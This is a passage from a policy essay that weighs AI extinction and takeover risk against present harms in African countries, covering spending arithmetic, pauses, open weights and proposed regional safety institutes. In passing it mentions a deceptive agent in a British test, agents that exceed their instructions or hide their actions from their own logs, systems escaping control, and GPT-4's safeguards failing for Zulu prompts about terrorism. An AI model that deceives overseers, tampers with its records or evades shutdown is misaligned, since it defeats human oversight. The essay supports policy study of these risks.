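Others think extinction is very unlikely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about it (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Marcus rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 (2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*), though he could be right about that even if the danger came later. He also thinks that constant talk of the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse.

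Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three of them at universities in Montreal and one at Google, gave a fuller argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They observe that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. AI does none of these things, because people supply its chips, electricity and repairs. It could do without people only if they first automated everything from mines to chip factories, and it could kill on a huge scale only if they gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. People could stop at each of those steps.

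This is a good argument against sudden extinction. It is weaker against a takeover, because a system that needed workers would have a reason to control people without killing them. Checkpoints also work only if people notice what is happening and are willing to stop. The deceptive agent in the British test is a reason to worry that people may not notice, and competing companies or armies may not be willing to stop.

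I don't think this evidence supports a precise figure. But at least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance at 5% or more, so it is hard to call a near-zero chance the scientific consensus.

### One per cent of 55 million

Suppose a country has 55 million people, about as many as Kenya, and the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is 1%. The expected number of deaths there is 1% of 55 million, or 550,000. This counts only people alive today, not future generations, so it does not depend on longtermism.

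It would be a mistake to compare the 550,000 with the number of lives that clinics save. The government cannot buy the whole risk away, so it has to estimate how much of the risk its spending would remove:

lives saved = population × chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed

| Chance of catastrophe | Spending removes 1/100 of it | Spending removes 1/1,000 | Spending removes 1/10,000 |
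|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 550 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 5,500 | 550 | 55 |
| 10% | 55,000 | 5,500 | 550 |

Suppose the government has $10 million that would save 2,000 lives if spent on clinics. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, spending the money on reducing AI risk would save more lives only if it removed more than 1/275 of the risk. If the chance is 10%, it would need to remove more than 1/2,750. An official who raises her estimate of the risk tenfold, but cuts her estimate of her country's influence over it to a tenth, should therefore leave her budget unchanged.

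A single African country probably has little influence over the risk. If risk fell in proportion to spending, and $10 million removed one part in 275 of it, $2.75 billion would remove it all. Manifund's figures suggest that philanthropists will spend about $1.85 billion in 2026 on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. At that rate, this would remove about two-thirds of the risk, which nobody seems to expect. Early or well-aimed money may achieve more than the average, but a minister could still choose the clinics without doubting Christiano's estimate of the risk.

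If African governments pooled their money, a smaller reduction in risk would justify the spending. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, so if the chance of catastrophe is 1%, cutting that risk by one part in 7,500 would be enough for the shared $10 million to match the clinics. Some useful actions also cost very little, such as voting for an international agreement on testing, which might be worthwhile even if it hardly changed the odds.

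Richards and colleagues compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Their objection applies to some longtermist arguments but not to this calculation, because the loss here is finite. A finite loss becomes unimportant if its probability, or our influence over that probability, is small enough.

Governments have more influence over disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. Jecker and colleagues note that preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. A ministry can build a public laboratory without permission from AI companies in California, and a laboratory that could identify an AI-designed disease could also identify cholera.

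### Measures that serve both aims

Testing models in African languages can uncover both present harms and catastrophic risks. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, give the example of GPT-4, whose safeguards failed when somebody asked for advice on terrorism in Zulu, a language with little training text. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a tester who speaks Zulu could check a new one for both dangerous advice and mistranslated prescriptions. Such testing would help against misuse but would do less against loss of control, which depends more on a system's goals than on the language people use with it.

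Incident reporting would also help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. The form a nurse uses to report a mistranslation could include a box for reporting an AI agent that exceeded its instructions. Investigators would need records that the agent could not alter, because an agent that hides its actions from people might also keep them out of its own log.

Developer liability works best for harms that leave someone able to sue. If a company had to compensate patients poisoned by its software, it would have a reason to test the software in Tigrinya before release. No claimant or court would survive an extinction, so liability could reduce that danger only by punishing smaller accidents with the same cause, such as an AI agent ignoring its instructions and emptying a bank's accounts. The law would also have to hold the developer itself liable. If only the local clinic or contractor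 had to pay, as critics fear would happen under Kenya's outsourcing Bill, the developer would have little reason to change anything.

People with different worries support limits on concentrated power. At a roundtable summarised by Digital Watch Observatory, Ambassador Philip Thigo of Kenya named AI that creates dependence and concentrates value outside Africa as one of the outcomes to avoid. A government could insist on the right to move its data to another supplier, or require a court's approval before police search a database of faces. Both rules would help now and would matter more as systems improved. Breaking up large AI companies is a harder case, because more rivals could speed up the race, and Christiano expects racing to increase the risk.

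### Pauses and regulators' time

A pause could conflict with present needs by delaying useful tools. Christiano thinks securing the laboratories would take months, possibly six to twelve. Suppose a better medical model would save 3,000 lives a year in the same country of 55 million. A twelve-month delay would mean 3,000 deaths that the model could have prevented, and would be worth it only if the pause cut the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 18,000. A pause that every major developer observed could easily reduce the risk that much, but one that some of them ignored might not reduce it at all.

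Christiano's proposal would stop work on training algorithms, so clinics could presumably keep the tools they have. But patients in countries with few doctors would probably lose the most from the delay, and their governments would have little say in it. Those governments could reasonably ask for cheap access to existing medical models in return for supporting the proposal.

The conflict over regulators' time is more immediate. If a data protection office with six investigators assigned two to frontier testing, it would lose a third of its capacity to investigate lending apps. Those two might also achieve little. Segun and colleagues report that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and that this shortage makes complex automated tests of frontier models difficult.

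The office could ask foreign institutes for their results instead. But Orembo points out that those institutes have access to many models only through voluntary arrangements with companies. Wiaterek and colleagues warn that countries outside the international network may miss information that others won't volunteer. Sending one person to the network's meetings would cost much less than running a frontier laboratory, and may be the best use of a small office's time on catastrophic risk.

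### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

The hardest conflict is over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, study it and train it further.

A hospital group in Kisumu might want an assistant in Dholuo, the local language. If it used an open-weight model, its engineers could train the assistant on local text, keep patients' records on their own machines and test every new version. A closed model would make the group dependent on a foreign company that could raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it.

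Openness helps African safety researchers too. A Brookings essay quotes Sienka Dounia, who works on the goals of AI systems, as saying he meets scepticism when he asks for access to models. Researchers don't need to ask for access to models they can download. The essay also describes a US rule of January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models and exempted 18 allies, none of them African. The rule didn't last, but it showed how quickly a foreign government could restrict African researchers' access.

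But nobody can recall published weights. If testers later find that a model gives useful help with biological weapons, the developer can fix its own copy but not the thousands already downloaded. The further training that teaches a model Dholuo can also remove its safeguards. A country with few laboratories and crowded hospitals would struggle to cope if somebody used such a model to start an epidemic, so Africans have a strong interest in limits on open weights as well as in access to them. Open weights would also make it harder to shut down a system that escaped control, because copies could be running anywhere.

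But Richards and colleagues warn that restricting open release could make AI less transparent and help monopolies, two of the problems that present-harms critics care about most. Restrictions could also leave a few companies in control of technology that a future dictator might want to buy.

The harm to African developers depends on which models the limits cover. In a study of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, which Brookings cites, only 1% had specialised AI chips on their own premises and another 4% paid for them online. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools. One specialised chip cost 75% of average annual income in Kenya. Most of these developers could not run the largest models themselves even if companies gave them away, although they might use them through a cheap hosting service. A limit on only the most dangerous models would therefore harm them much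 less than a general ban on open weights.

I think the best rule would leave small models alone and require outside tests for dangerous abilities before a company publishes the weights of a very capable model. Regulators should set the threshold by what a model can do, because a limit based on computing power could eventually catch models that the hospital needs. Brookings suggests that African governments negotiate for access in international agreements, and they could offer to support this rule in exchange for guaranteed access for their researchers and hospitals. The rule would still fail if a developer in another country published an equally dangerous model without testing it.

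### Two proposals for an African institute

Segun and colleagues proposed a five-point plan in 2025. Orembo made a narrower proposal in 2026 for a regional safety institute that would work through the African Union. The table shows what each part would do.

| Proposal | For present harms | For catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Segun and colleagues: human rights approach | Legal protection and a say for affected communities | Little direct effect |
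| Segun and colleagues: African AI safety institute | Tests of locally developed models; help for regulators | Frontier tests, if it gets enough computing power |
| Segun and colleagues: public education | Better defence against fakes and misinformation | Some public pressure for oversight |
| Segun and colleagues: early-warning system | Detection of fakes and organised disinformation in more than 25 languages | Little on loss of control |
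| Segun and colleagues: yearly African Union forum | Model rules and a yearly report on incidents | Joint bargaining with AI companies |
| Orembo: regional institute | Tests of imported systems in African languages and institutions | Shared expertise to test imported frontier models |

The two institutes would overlap a good deal. The main difference is that Segun and colleagues describe theirs as testing locally developed models, while Orembo concentrates on imported ones. Orembo's seems the better starting point, since African countries mostly use systems built elsewhere. She also wants civil society groups to be integral to the work, because they often hear about harms long before officials do.

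For catastrophic risk, the forum may be the most valuable part of either proposal. Segun and colleagues want all 55 African Union members to take part for at least ten years and negotiate jointly with technology companies. One country has little to offer a company in California, but together the members represent a market of 1.5 billion people and might persuade it to share test results.

The early-warning system worries me more. It would scan social media, messages and radio for fakes and "incendiary narratives", and a government could also use it to find its critics. Segun and colleagues themselves mention that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts. Putting the system under independent control should come before making it work in 25 languages.

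As a quicker route, Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that the Africa AI Council, which an alliance of 40 African countries initiated, convene existing experts at once and then create a permanent task force for both present and catastrophic risks. However, they expect the council to focus on innovation and avoid heavy regulation, so its task force might struggle to delay a product the council wanted to promote.

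Some of this work has begun. Julius (2025) reports in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* that the University of Cape Town opened its African safety hub with the Global Center on AI Governance in September 2025. The hub is a university laboratory and cannot order a company to submit a model for testing. Kenya has joined the international network of safety institutes, and its Communications Authority supervises trials of new AI applications. The African Union has appointed experts to advise on AI, peace and security.

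The newest body is in Eswatini, where the national standards authority and AICE Africa launched a safety and standards centre on 27 October 2026. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) describes plans for a laboratory that would test AI systems against local conditions. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that the centre also aims to reduce dependence on assessments from abroad. Eswatini has little more than a million people, so the laboratory will probably need staff and money from its neighbours to test for other countries too.
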